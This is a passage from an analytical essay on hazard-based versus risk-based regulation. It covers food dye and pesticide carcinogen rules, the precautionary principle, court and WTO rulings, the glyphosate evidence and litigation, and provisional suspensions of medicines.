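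Once the FDA has accepted a positive cancer study, a hazard-only rule prevents a company from keeping an additive on sale by producing a lower exposure estimate or a new theory of how the tumours arose. This protects the public if the estimate or theory is wrong, but it also means the FDA must ignore explanations that are right. The agency cannot treat Red No. 3 differently from a dye that damages human DNA at ordinary doses, or consider whether the colours that replace it will be safer. It must also disregard later studies that find no effect, however many there are. The same problem arose decades earlier with saccharin, which caused tumours in rats that proved not to indicate a risk to people.

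The case is weaker evidence that a simple trigger is quick. The clause specified what the FDA had to do once it found that the dye caused cancer, but did not make the agency act promptly on that finding. The FDA revoked the listing only after outsiders petitioned. Even then, it gave food manufacturers until 15 January 2027 to reformulate, and makers of swallowed medicines until 18 January 2028. Products made with certified dye before those dates will remain lawful to sell. The long deadlines fit the agency's view that nobody was in danger.

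### The EU's cut-off for pesticides

European pesticide law contains a similar trigger, but with exceptions that depend on exposure. *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) governs active substances, the ingredients that kill or repel pests. Under its preamble, the European Union may approve a substance only if the applicant has demonstrated that it clearly benefits crops and is not expected to harm human or animal health. In principle, the applicant must first submit a complete set of safety studies, so it cannot avoid the trigger by declining to test.

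Assessors then decide whether the substance belongs in one of the EU's categories of carcinogen. These are separate from IARC's groups:

- **Category 1A** is for known human carcinogens, largely on evidence from people.
- **Category 1B** is for presumed human carcinogens, largely on evidence from animals.
- **Category 2** is for suspected carcinogens, with weaker evidence.

A substance fails on this ground if it is in category 1A or 1B, but not if it is in category 2. Convincing animal evidence alone can put a substance in 1B, whereas IARC would normally place the same substance only in Group 2B. But before the EU's assessors choose a category, they may consider whether the process behind an animal tumour operates in people, which is the kind of evidence the FDA had to disregard for Red No. 3. Once they have chosen 1A or 1B, the ban follows.

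The first exception applies if people's exposure to the substance is negligible under realistic conditions of use. This means that users must apply the product in a closed system or in some other way that excludes human contact, and that residues in food must not exceed a very low default limit, generally 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. A company cannot qualify by showing that farm workers would receive a small dose that probably does no harm, which makes the exception harder to exploit than an ordinary risk assessment.

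The other exception, for emergencies, lets the European Union approve a substance for up to five years if it is necessary to control a serious danger to plant health that farmers cannot contain by other means. The approval must include measures to minimize exposure. The exception excludes all category 1A carcinogens, as well as category 1B carcinogens that have no threshold (a dose below which a substance does not cause the harm). Legislators were thus willing to tolerate some animal carcinogens temporarily, but not those for which any dose might add to the risk.

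The cut-off excludes substances that legislators considered too dangerous to judge by exposure estimates. The remaining substances still have to go through the ordinary risk assessment.

### The precautionary principle

Much of this legislation is based on the precautionary principle, which the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The precautionary principle* (2016) traces to German law in the 1970s. The principle is more flexible than the Delaney Clause, and its official versions do not require a government to ban something just because it has been linked to harm.

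The most influential wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The principle does not require governments to act, and a government could still reject a measure that would cost too much for the protection it gave.

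The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) turned the principle into a procedure and applied it to human, animal and plant health as well as the environment. Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect. Scientists then evaluate the evidence as fully as they can and describe what remains uncertain. The principle applies only if they cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Political decision-makers must then judge whether the possible danger is acceptable, and may decide to do nothing.

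If they do act, the European Commission expects the measure to meet several conditions. It should be:

- proportionate to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen;
- non-discriminatory, and consistent with earlier measures in similar cases;
- based on an examination of the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting;
- open to review as new scientific data appear.

The authorities may also require a producer to supply the missing evidence by proving that its product is not dangerous. According to EUR-Lex, they must decide this case by case and cannot impose this requirement on every product.

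Proportionality means that a ban is one option among several, since a warning label, a limit on who may use a product or a lower permitted dose might provide enough protection. The review condition means that a restriction should last only while the evidence is incomplete and the risk still seems too high to accept. Examining costs partly answers the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that precautions create their own risks.

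A permanent ban on Red No. 3 would be hard to defend under these conditions. The FDA thought it could already judge the risk to people, so scientific uncertainty was no longer the main difficulty. A review in light of the newer studies would also have favoured keeping the dye. The precautionary principle, as the Commission interprets it, is therefore closer to the third position, provisional restriction, than to the first. It can justify a quick response to a hazard, but the authorities must later review the decision.

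This flexibility weakens the advantages of a simple trigger. Neither the Rio Declaration nor the Commission fixes how severe a threat must be, or how strong the evidence for it. Garnett and Parsons's *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* compares uses of the principle in EU law on several attributes, including severity and the standard of evidence. Companies and campaigners can argue about both in every case. Legislators avoid these arguments when they write a fixed cut-off.

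### Changes to EU rules in 2025 and 2026

The EU has been revising several of its hazard-based rules, mainly to reduce costs for businesses. One of these rules generally bans carcinogens from cosmetics, along with substances that cause mutations or harm reproduction. In 2025 the Commission proposed to relax the ban. According to the campaign group HEJSupport's *EU Commission sidelined on full carcinogens` ban in cosmetics* (2026), the change would have let companies use substances that cause cancer when people swallow or inhale them. The proposal implied that such a substance might be harmless in a product for the skin, which is an argument about exposure.

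The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected that exemption in a June 2026 deal but agreed to set staggered deadlines for removing newly banned substances. According to the European Parliament's *Chemicals*, the deadlines depend on what the company does and why its request for an exemption fails.

| Situation | Company must stop placing products on the market | Products must leave the shelves |
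|---|---|---|
| Company seeks no exemption | after 6 months | after 12 months |
| EU refuses an exemption on safety grounds | after 3 months | after 9 months |
| EU refuses because a suitable alternative exists | after 24 months | after 36 months |

If a company asks for an exemption, the deadline period starts only after the decision on its request. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council and Parliament strike deal to simplify requirements for chemical products* reports the Council's explanation that the length of each deadline should reflect the underlying risk. Risk therefore now influences how quickly a substance must be removed, although the hazard still determines whether it must be. If the experts consider a product safe, the company can keep selling it for up to three years even though an alternative exists.

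The Parliament approved the law on 22 October 2026 by 477 votes to 59, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026). National ministers approved it in November. The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reports that publication was due before the end of the year. The law also postpones revised rules on chemical labelling from 2028 to 2030. Most of its amendments on classification and labelling change how labels are formatted and updated, not the evidence needed to classify a carcinogen.

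Pesticides have caused a larger dispute. Approvals currently expire, and companies have to apply to renew them. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would remove the time limit on approvals for most active substances. The Commission argued that routine renewals take up experts who could be assessing newer and less harmful substances. It could still order a full renewal or a targeted reassessment of particular substances. If farmers had no reasonable alternative to a pesticide that lost its approval, they could keep using it for up to three years, twice the present maximum.

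The campaign group foodwatch's *Omnibus on food* (2025) opposes the plan but says the emergency exception would not cover substances officially classified as known or presumed carcinogens. Its main concern is that authorities would look for new hazards less often. Foodwatch says most of the EU's pesticide bans, including those on mancozeb and chlorpyrifos, came at periodic renewals. The objection is serious because even an absolute cut-off cannot catch a carcinogen that nobody has re-examined since its first approval. The Commission could fill the gap by ordering reassessments, but foodwatch notes that nothing would oblige the Commission to do so.

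In September 2026, 573 researchers, doctors and other experts asked the Parliament to pause the reform until there was an independent assessment of its effects on health and the environment. Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026) reports that they also questioned the Commission's reason for the reform, citing a European Food Safety Authority statement that a modest increase in the Authority's resources could significantly speed up work on the backlog.

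Later that month national governments agreed on a less drastic version, which would give unlimited approvals only to low-risk substances. Most others would get 15 years at first and 25 years at each renewal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). The governments also supported lowering the permitted residues of particularly hazardous banned pesticides in imported food to "technical zero", but only after an impact assessment. They hoped for a deal with the Parliament by the end of 2026. When *X Marks The Spot* (Thin, 2026) criticized the package in late November, the Parliament's lead negotiators were proposing to go further than the Commission.

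## The case for waiting until the risk is measured

A hazard-only law treats a dye that probably harms nobody the same as a chemical that might kill thousands. People who think regulators should wait for a measured risk consider this a basic defect, because they want a restriction only if the harm it prevents justifies its cost. Some advocates of evidence-based AI policy reason similarly.

### Carcinogens that differ ten-million-fold

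The scientific argument for waiting starts with differences in potency. Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2021), in *The codification of hazard and its impact*, note that chemicals in the same cancer category can differ in potency by a factor of up to ten million. If one microgram a day of the most potent chemical caused tumours in a certain share of rats, it would take ten grams a day of the least potent to do the same. A regulator who knows only that both are carcinogens can't tell which to control first, or how strictly.

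Doe and colleagues describe three levels at which assessors can code the results of safety tests:

- **Level 1 (yes or no):** Assessors decide only whether a chemical can cause a type of harm. The rules then treat every chemical that can cause it alike.
- **Level 2 (bands):** Assessors sort chemicals into a few categories, typically three to five, by how severe the harm is or how small a dose causes it. Regulators already do this for skin irritants.
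- **Level 3 (a continuous scale):** Assessors calculate an acceptable exposure for each chemical. If the highest harmless dose in animals is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, they might divide it by 100, to allow for differences between species and between people, and set a limit of 0.1 milligrams.

IARC's groups and the EU's carcinogen categories rank the strength of the evidence, so Doe and colleagues place both at level 1, even though they look like bands. They think the long dispute between supporters of hazard-based and risk-based rules is really about yes-or-no classification. When there are only two categories and one leads to a ban, companies and campaigners both have a strong reason to fight over borderline chemicals, and each side collects evidence to support its own case. With more bands, a mistake at a boundary would make a rule somewhat too strict or too lax.

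An expert group advising the EU had already devised such bands for carcinogens. It based them on the T25, the daily dose that gives tumours to a quarter of the animals in a study. A T25 below 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight means high potency, and one above 100 means low potency. The EU uses these bands only to set concentration limits for carcinogens in commercial mixtures. Doe and colleagues would also use them to classify carcinogens.

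In *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity*, Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2022) proposed a scheme that combines a chemical's potency with the way it causes cancer.

| | Causes mutations directly | Promotes cancer in another specific way, such as by stimulating cells to divide | Damages tissue, and the damage leads to cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High potency** | A | A | B |
| **Medium potency** | A | B | C |
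| **Low potency** | B | C | C |

Substances in category A would face strict controls, possibly including a ban like the EU's cut-off for pesticides. Aflatoxin B1, a potent mould toxin that damages DNA, would be in this category. Regulators would set exposure limits for substances in B and C. Red No. 3 would probably be in B, because it is suspected of acting through hormones and its effects on rats began at medium doses.

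The same ten people wrote both papers. The listed affiliations show that one of them, Douglas Wolf, worked for the pesticide manufacturer Syngenta and five others were consultants. Pesticide companies would benefit if exposure limits replaced automatic bans, so readers have reason to check the argument carefully. The EU's own guidance confirms the central fact about potency. It gives an even wider range, with the dose needed to cause tumours in animals varying by a factor of up to a billion.

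Under the proposal, a regulator could take potency into account almost as soon as a hazard came to light, because a rodent study that reveals a hazard usually provides an estimate of potency too. Doe and colleagues point out that all three levels use the same animal studies. This also answers one of the main objections to waiting, that epidemiologists may need decades to measure a cancer risk in people.

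Such an estimate would still be rough, because turning it into a human risk requires the extrapolations and exposure figures that supporters of hazard triggers distrust. Doe and colleagues also accept that yes-or-no coding was understandable in the early days of chemical safety, when scientists knew little about mechanisms or dose-response relationships. They say it can still be justified if no exposure level is free of harm. A regulator facing an unfamiliar hazard may know as little as those scientists did, so the argument is strongest for well-studied chemicals.

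### The Benzene decision

Some laws require a finding of risk before an agency can act. The best-known American example concerns benzene, which causes leukaemia and is used as a solvent and found in petrol. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Nobody disputed that benzene was a carcinogen, but the evidence came mostly from workers who had breathed much higher concentrations. OSHA reasoned that because no safe level was known, it should set the lowest feasible limit. It did not estimate how many cases of leukaemia the change would prevent.

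The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene decision. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion. Three other justices supported its main holding, and a fifth agreed with the result for a different reason. Stevens held that before setting a standard, OSHA had to show that workers faced a significant risk and that the standard would reduce it, because a workplace can be "safe" without being free of all risk.

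Stevens gave two examples to explain "significant". If a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and try to reduce it. Stevens left the agency to decide where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million. OSHA has since used one in a thousand over a working lifetime as a benchmark.

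The Court required OSHA to estimate the risk, which is much easier than counting deaths at the exposure in question. OSHA does not need to calculate an exact probability or wait for scientific certainty. It may use cautious assumptions that risk protecting workers too much, as long as reputable scientists support them.

Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. The aftermath gives his objection some support. OSHA estimated that the risk at the old limit was well above one in a thousand, and in 1987 it issued the same limit of 1 part per million that the Court had struck down. By then workers had spent nine more years under the old limit, though the ruling was not the only cause of the delay.

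### Hormones in beef

International trade law also requires governments to assess risks. The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as contaminated food and pests. Article 5.1 requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to base such rules on a risk assessment appropriate to the circumstances.

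The main test came when the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban, holding that a rule must have a rational relationship to a risk assessment. But the assessment did not have to produce a number, and the risk did not have to reach a minimum size. A government could also rely on the views of a minority of respected scientists.

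The European Communities lost because their evidence was too general. Their studies identified a hazard, by showing that the hormones could cause cancer, but did not examine the risk from residues in meat. One expert, George Lucier, had estimated that about one woman in a million would get breast cancer from eating beef produced with oestrogens. The Appellate Body did not consider this enough, because Lucier had not studied such residues himself and the other experts disagreed with him.

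Article 5.7 lets a member restrict a product provisionally, using whatever relevant information it has, when the scientific evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment. The member must then seek the evidence needed for a more objective assessment and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Europe did not regard its ban as provisional, so it relied on the precautionary principle instead of this article. The Appellate Body replied that the principle is reflected in Article 5.7 but cannot override the duty to assess risk in Article 5.1.

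The SPS Agreement thus applies the second position to permanent restrictions and the third to early ones. Europe kept its ban, and in 1999 the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs. In 2003 Europe reclassified the ban as provisional for five of the six hormones and kept it permanent for the sixth, oestradiol.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein makes a more general argument for measuring risks, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues against a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which regulators must block an activity that might cause serious harm until somebody proves it safe, because regulation can cause serious harm too. If a government blocks nuclear power because of possible accidents, utilities may burn more coal, and the air pollution may kill people. If it delays a new medicine to look for side effects, some patients may die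 for lack of treatment.

A regulator who applied the strong principle consistently would have to block the product, the ban on it and the decision to do nothing, because each might cause serious harm. Sunstein concludes that the principle is paralysing. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice dangers such as a vivid accident or an unfamiliar chemical more readily than the harm from higher food prices or a missing medicine. He proposes comparing the risks of every option, which requires at least rough estimates of their size.

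Defenders of precaution reply that a properly limited principle does not lead to this paralysis. The Rio Declaration limits the principle to serious threats, and the European Commission requires measures based on it to be proportionate. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, which bars regulators from using the principle to justify a measure that the principle would also rule out. Suppose a pesticide might cause birth defects, and banning it would make bread slightly more expensive. Only the birth defects count as serious harm, so the principle gives a reason for the ban and none against it. If the ban might cause a famine, the principle would also give a reason against it.

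The reply succeeds against the charge of paralysis, and Sunstein himself defends a narrower principle for potential catastrophes. His objection still applies to laws like the Delaney Clause, which rule out comparing risks. But anyone who gives this reply has accepted that officials need to know more than that a hazard exists. They can't judge whether a threat is serious enough, or a measure proportionate, without some idea of how likely the harm is, though a crude idea may be enough.

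### How experts disagreed about glyphosate

People often use glyphosate, the weedkiller Monsanto introduced as Roundup in 1974, to illustrate the difference between hazard and risk. IARC put it in Group 2A in 2015, based on limited evidence that it causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, in people, sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence. Regulators in the United States and Europe disagreed. FactCheck.org's *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026) sets out the findings of the main reviews.

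| Reviewer | Tumours in rodents | Genetic damage | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Sufficient evidence | Strong evidence | Probably carcinogenic |
| Joint committee of the WHO and the UN's food agency, 2016 | None in rats; possible in mice at very high doses | None in mammals that swallowed it | Unlikely to cause cancer through food |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2017 | None due to glyphosate | No mutations when swallowed | Not likely to cause cancer |
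| European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), 2022 | No convincing evidence | Does not cause mutations | Not classified as a carcinogen |

A common explanation is that IARC asked whether glyphosate could cause cancer at any dose, whereas the others asked whether it did so at ordinary exposures. This explanation fits the joint committee, which was assessing residues in food, and whose conclusion is compatible with IARC's. David Eastmond, a toxicologist on the committee, told FactCheck.org that tumours in mice at very high doses were not relevant to that assessment.

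The explanation does not work for ECHA, which, like IARC, classifies hazards and leaves decisions about exposure to others. The EPA does assess risk, but "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" is its conclusion at the earlier step of deciding whether there is a hazard at all. Both agencies therefore disagreed with IARC on much the same question.

Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022), in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, reached a similar conclusion after a workshop on disputed chemicals. They say the agencies disagreed mainly because they read the animal studies differently, rather than because they had different mandates. Their group was not neutral, since it included Vincent Cogliano and Kurt Straif, who had both led the IARC Monographs programme, and Christopher Portier, who has testified for plaintiffs suing Monsanto. But anyone can check the statistical practices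 they criticize.

One dispute concerns two tests of whether tumours are due to chance. A pairwise test compares one dosed group with the controls. A trend test looks for a rise in tumours across all the groups as the dose increases. Suppose researchers divide 200 mice equally among a control group and three evenly spaced doses, and find 0, 0, 1 and 3 tumours. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the top-dose group and the controls about 12% of the time, so the pairwise test is not significant at the usual 5% level. Chance would produce an overall rise this steep about 2% of the time, so the trend test is significant.

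Under the EPA's guidelines, a significant result in either a trend test or a pairwise test is enough to rule out chance. According to Chartres and colleagues, the EPA and the European Food Safety Authority nevertheless dismissed positive trends partly because the pairwise tests were not significant. Requiring both tests to be significant makes an agency more likely to miss a real carcinogen.

The agencies are also cautious for statistical reasons. A rodent study covers many organs in both sexes, and more comparisons produce more false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. Results for rare tumours can also depend on a single animal. In the example above, one tumour among the control mice would raise the trend test's p-value from about 2% to about 12%. Similarly, a re-examination of one glyphosate mouse study found a previously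 unnoticed kidney tumour in the control group.

Combining studies is one way to separate a real effect from a false alarm. The EPA's scientific advisers recommended this, and Portier (2020) later reanalysed the long-term rodent studies in *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate*. Chartres and colleagues say pooling the data showed consistent results for many of the tumours. Critics of IARC can reply that it had less evidence because it uses only public data, while regulators also see companies' confidential studies. Eastmond thinks these extra studies partly explain why his committee found little sign of genetic damage.

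Risk assessment would not have avoided this dispute. If an agency decides there is no hazard, it has no cancer risk to calculate, and a mistake in that decision affects every later step.

### What the human studies can settle

Unlike many chemicals, glyphosate has been studied in large numbers of users. The Agricultural Health Study has followed more than 54,000 licensed American pesticide applicators for many years. Its 2018 analysis found no statistically significant association between glyphosate and any type of cancer. The heaviest users had more cases of acute myeloid leukaemia, but too few to rule out chance. Participants reported their pesticide use before anyone knew who would fall ill, so recall bias cannot explain the finding.

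The earlier case-control studies had raised more concern, but many were small, and some did not account for other pesticides. In 2019 Luoping Zhang and colleagues combined the available studies, including the Agricultural Health Study, and concentrated on the most heavily exposed people. They found that this group had a 41% higher rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma than people who did not use glyphosate. The EPA questioned the focus on the heaviest users. Zhang, who has been an expert witness for plaintiffs, replied that if glyphosate causes cancer, the effect should be largest in that group.

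Regulators who insist on a measured risk still have to decide which measurement to believe, and that choice can affect whether a hazard meets the Benzene decision's test. About 2 in 100 Americans develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma in their lifetime. If heavy use of glyphosate raised that by 41%, it would cause about 8 extra cases per 1,000 heavy users, well above Stevens's figure of one in a thousand. If the 2018 analysis is right, heavy use might cause no extra cases.

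Neither estimate is much use for judging the risk to people exposed to glyphosate only through food, at far lower levels. The main recent evidence about them comes from a rat study published in June 2025, which found several kinds of tumour at doses based on European safety limits. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment replied that the study's unusual design made it hard to compare with earlier ones, which had found no such effect at much higher doses. Alan Boobis, who led the 2016 joint committee and co-wrote the papers on potency, complained that the researchers had been reluctant to share their raw data. Monsanto's conduct has also damaged trust. In December 2025 a journal retracted a review of glyphosate's safety, published in 2000, because an internal email suggested that Monsanto had ghostwritten it.

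In March 2026 a group of scientists meeting in Seattle concluded that there was enough evidence to regulate glyphosate. The New Lede's *Scientists call for urgent action on glyphosate, citing strong links to cancer* (2026) quotes their statement that "no additional delays in regulation of glyphosate can be justified".

New government reviews in November 2026 supported them in part. In late 2025, the US health department, led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had once worked on a lawsuit against Monsanto, had asked the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) to examine the evidence. The institute's scientists posted three preprints. *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (Gillam, 2026) reports that one found a "positive association" between glyphosate-based weedkillers and cancers of the blood and lymphatic system. Another found that glyphosate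 caused several types of tumour in animals, according to *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (Inland News Today, 2026). Even *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against the weedkiller, acknowledges some inconsistency in the human studies.

The reviews contain no new experiments. Health Nerd (2026) makes this criticism in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* and argues that the existing data give little support for a link. The reviewers also did not reach a verdict. According to NIEHS's *Protocol Development*, they first planned to grade the evidence but later dropped that step from the papers. The preprints are best seen as another reading of the disputed studies, by scientists outside both IARC and the pesticide agencies. They make it harder to dismiss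 IARC's conclusion as an outlier but do not provide a better estimate of the risk.

### The lawsuits and the next federal review

Regulators kept glyphosate on sale, but people who had used Roundup, a glyphosate weedkiller, sued its maker. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026) reports about 200,000 claims. Bayer, which bought Roundup's maker, Monsanto, in 2018, denies that the product causes cancer. Only a couple of dozen cases have reached a jury, with mixed results. Even so, the lawsuits have led Bayer to remove glyphosate from the versions of Roundup it sells to American households.

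The most successful claim was that Monsanto should have warned customers about cancer. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a Missouri jury awarded $1.25 million to John Durnell, who had used Roundup for two decades before developing non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2 on 25 June 2026. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains that federal law forbids states to add to or change its labelling requirements for pesticides. The majority held that a state court does this if it penalizes a company for using the label the EPA approved. Users can still sue on other grounds, such as a defective design.

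Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that an approval is only the EPA's judgement, which may be wrong or become outdated as evidence accumulates. Before the ruling, a jury could order a company to compensate users for a missing warning even if the EPA saw no risk. Now, users who want a cancer warning on the label depend much more on the EPA to recognize a mistake.

On 20 November 2026 a Missouri judge approved a settlement under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over as long as 21 years. It covers people who already have non-Hodgkin lymphoma and those who develop it later, if their exposure began before February 2026. Average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on a person's age, illness and use of the product. Gerson Smoger, a lawyer who opposed the deal, complained that it allows exposure to continue by leaving glyphosate on the market.

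The EPA is still reviewing glyphosate. A federal appeals court threw out its previous cancer finding in 2022, partly because the agency had not followed its own guidelines. In September 2026 the EPA agreed to share research with the health department, but it alone will decide whether and how companies may sell the weedkiller (Martin 2026, *EPA and HHS Expand Scientific Review of Glyphosate*). The agency expects to finish an updated risk assessment in early 2027 (Neeley 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*), almost twelve years after IARC's classification.

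## Suspending medicines on early reports while studies continue

Glyphosate has stayed on sale while agencies argue about its risk, but medicines regulators often impose restrictions before a risk is settled. When doctors report serious harm in a few patients, an agency can suspend or limit a medicine's use while it looks for better evidence. It then lifts the restriction, makes it permanent or replaces it with a milder one. Medicines are the main working example of the third position, provisional restriction.

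### From a report to a signal

Even a trial that finds no serious harm can miss a rare one, so agencies depend heavily on reports from doctors, patients and companies once a medicine is on sale. The United States collects reports about vaccines in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme. A report records only a suspicion, and many doctors who see a real reaction never report it.

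Agencies search these databases for reactions that are reported unusually often with one medicine. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose 20 of 400 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 2,000 of 200,000 reports about all other drugs. Liver failure appears in 5% of the first group and 1% of the second, so the ratio is 5. In 2001, Stephen Evans and colleagues described the method and suggested following up a reaction if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2 and a statistical test indicated that chance was an unlikely explanation.

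The ratio compares reports with other reports. An analyst can calculate it without knowing how many people took the drug, so it does not measure risk. A news story can also raise it by prompting more people to report a reaction.

A signal is information that suggests a new link between a medicine and a harm strongly enough to justify investigation. Assessors then read the individual cases. A single illness months after a dose is much less persuasive than a reaction that starts soon after a dose, stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient resumes it. Many signals lead only to a new warning in the leaflet, or to no action.

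### Interim measures in the European Union

If a signal casts doubt on whether a medicine should stay on sale, the European Union can open a formal review known as a referral. Article 20 of Regulation 726/2004 covers medicines that the EU itself has authorised. Article 107i of Directive 2001/83 is an urgent procedure for cases where at least one of the medicines has a national licence. The two procedures follow broadly similar steps:

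1. The European Commission or a member state starts the review. A country uses Article 107i when, for example, it is considering suspending a licence because of safety data.
2. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) announces the review and gathers evidence from the company and others.
3. If delay would be dangerous, a country can suspend the medicine in its own territory at once, but must give its reasons by the next working day. The Commission can also order temporary measures for medicines that the EU has authorised.
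4. Expert committees assess the evidence. Under Article 107i, the EMA's safety committee has 60 days to make a recommendation, and a second committee then has 30 days to adopt a position.
5. The authorities lift, change or confirm the restriction. In an Article 20 review, the Commission makes the final decision, which binds every member state.

Regulators can restrict a medicine at the third step on little more than evidence of a hazard. The review continues whether or not they do, so someone has to reconsider any restriction they impose.

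### Phenformin and the "imminent hazard" power

In the United States, the FDA must normally offer a manufacturer a hearing before withdrawing a drug's approval, and the process can take years. In 1962 Congress created an exception. If the health secretary finds an "imminent hazard to the public health", the secretary can suspend the approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The secretary cannot delegate this decision.

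In July 1977, Joseph Califano became the first secretary to use the power, against the diabetes drug phenformin. The drug could cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 1976, FDA advisers had recommended removing it from the market. The Health Research Group, a consumer organization, had petitioned for an immediate suspension.

Officials estimated that each year between 0.25 and 4 of every 1,000 phenformin users developed lactic acidosis, and that about half of them died. More than 300,000 Americans were taking the drug. For 300,000 users, the estimates imply about 40 to 600 deaths a year. Califano therefore had a rough measure of the risk, but its upper end was sixteen times its lower end.

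He also considered how likely the FDA was to withdraw the drug eventually, how much harm it would do in the meantime, what would happen to patients who stopped taking it, and whether a milder measure would work. He gave doctors 90 days to move their patients to other treatments. Some doctors sued, but in *Forsham v. Califano* a federal court refused to block the suspension and accepted that a hazard could be imminent without being a sudden crisis. The FDA held its hearing and withdrew approval permanently in 1978.

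A wide range of risk estimates was enough to support suspension because most patients could control their diabetes in another way. For them, even the lowest estimated risk, about 1 death a year per 8,000 users, was hard to justify.

### The evidence behind 462 withdrawals

The most thorough study of what regulators and companies know when they remove a medicine is *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016). They searched official databases, textbooks and journals for prescription medicines withdrawn in at least one country between 1953 and 2013, leaving out products that companies had removed for purely commercial reasons or because of contamination. For each remaining medicine, they recorded the strongest evidence available before the year of the first withdrawal.

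| Strongest evidence | Medicines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews, which combine all suitable studies | 6 | 1% |
| Randomized trials | 27 | 6% |
| Non-randomized studies that followed groups of patients | 43 | 9% |
| Case reports | 330 | 71% |
| Reasoning from mechanisms | 56 | 12% |

Animal studies were the basis for 49 of the withdrawals, or 11%. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal, in 81 cases, and deaths contributed to 114 withdrawals.

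Case reports were the strongest evidence for withdrawing 58 of the 68 withdrawn medicines launched in the 1950s (85%), but only 9 of the 26 launched from 2000 to 2008 (35%). For the 1990s, the paper gives 64%, although its counts, 27 of 45, make 60%.

These withdrawals were often slow, even though the evidence was thin. Half of the medicines stayed on sale everywhere for at least six years after the first published report of the reaction. For those launched after 1960, the median delay was three years. Over time, reports of reactions have tended to appear sooner after launch, but among these later medicines the delay between report and withdrawal did not consistently shorten. Countries also disagreed about what to withdraw, as only 43 products were withdrawn worldwide and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

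The coding records the strongest published evidence, which is not necessarily what persuaded an agency, since the agency may have seen a company's unpublished data. The "case reports" category also includes case-control studies, which do have a comparison group, but this probably makes little difference. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs to which deaths have been attributed* (2015), a study by the same researchers of 95 medicines withdrawn over deaths, attributed 79 withdrawals to case reports and only three to case-control studies.

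The fall since 2000 is based on only 26 medicines. The data also leave out any drug from those years that a company or agency withdrew after 2013, and these slower withdrawals might have been based on different evidence.

More importantly, the sample contains only withdrawn medicines, and many others prompted similar reports but stayed on sale. The study therefore shows that agencies and companies often acted on case reports, but not how often those reports were right.

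Most of these withdrawals were also not provisional. Onakpoya and colleagues want agencies to consider temporary suspensions and start formal studies sooner. Their earlier paper cites a check on 63 suspected reactions that doctors reported in five journals in 1997, which found that researchers had never evaluated 52 of them in detail.

### RotaShield

RotaShield shows that suspending a medicine can quickly lead to its risk being measured. It was an oral vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The FDA licensed it in August 1998, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended it for all American infants.

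The suspected harm was intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Some infants need surgery. In trials before approval, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and 1 of about 4,600 others developed it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

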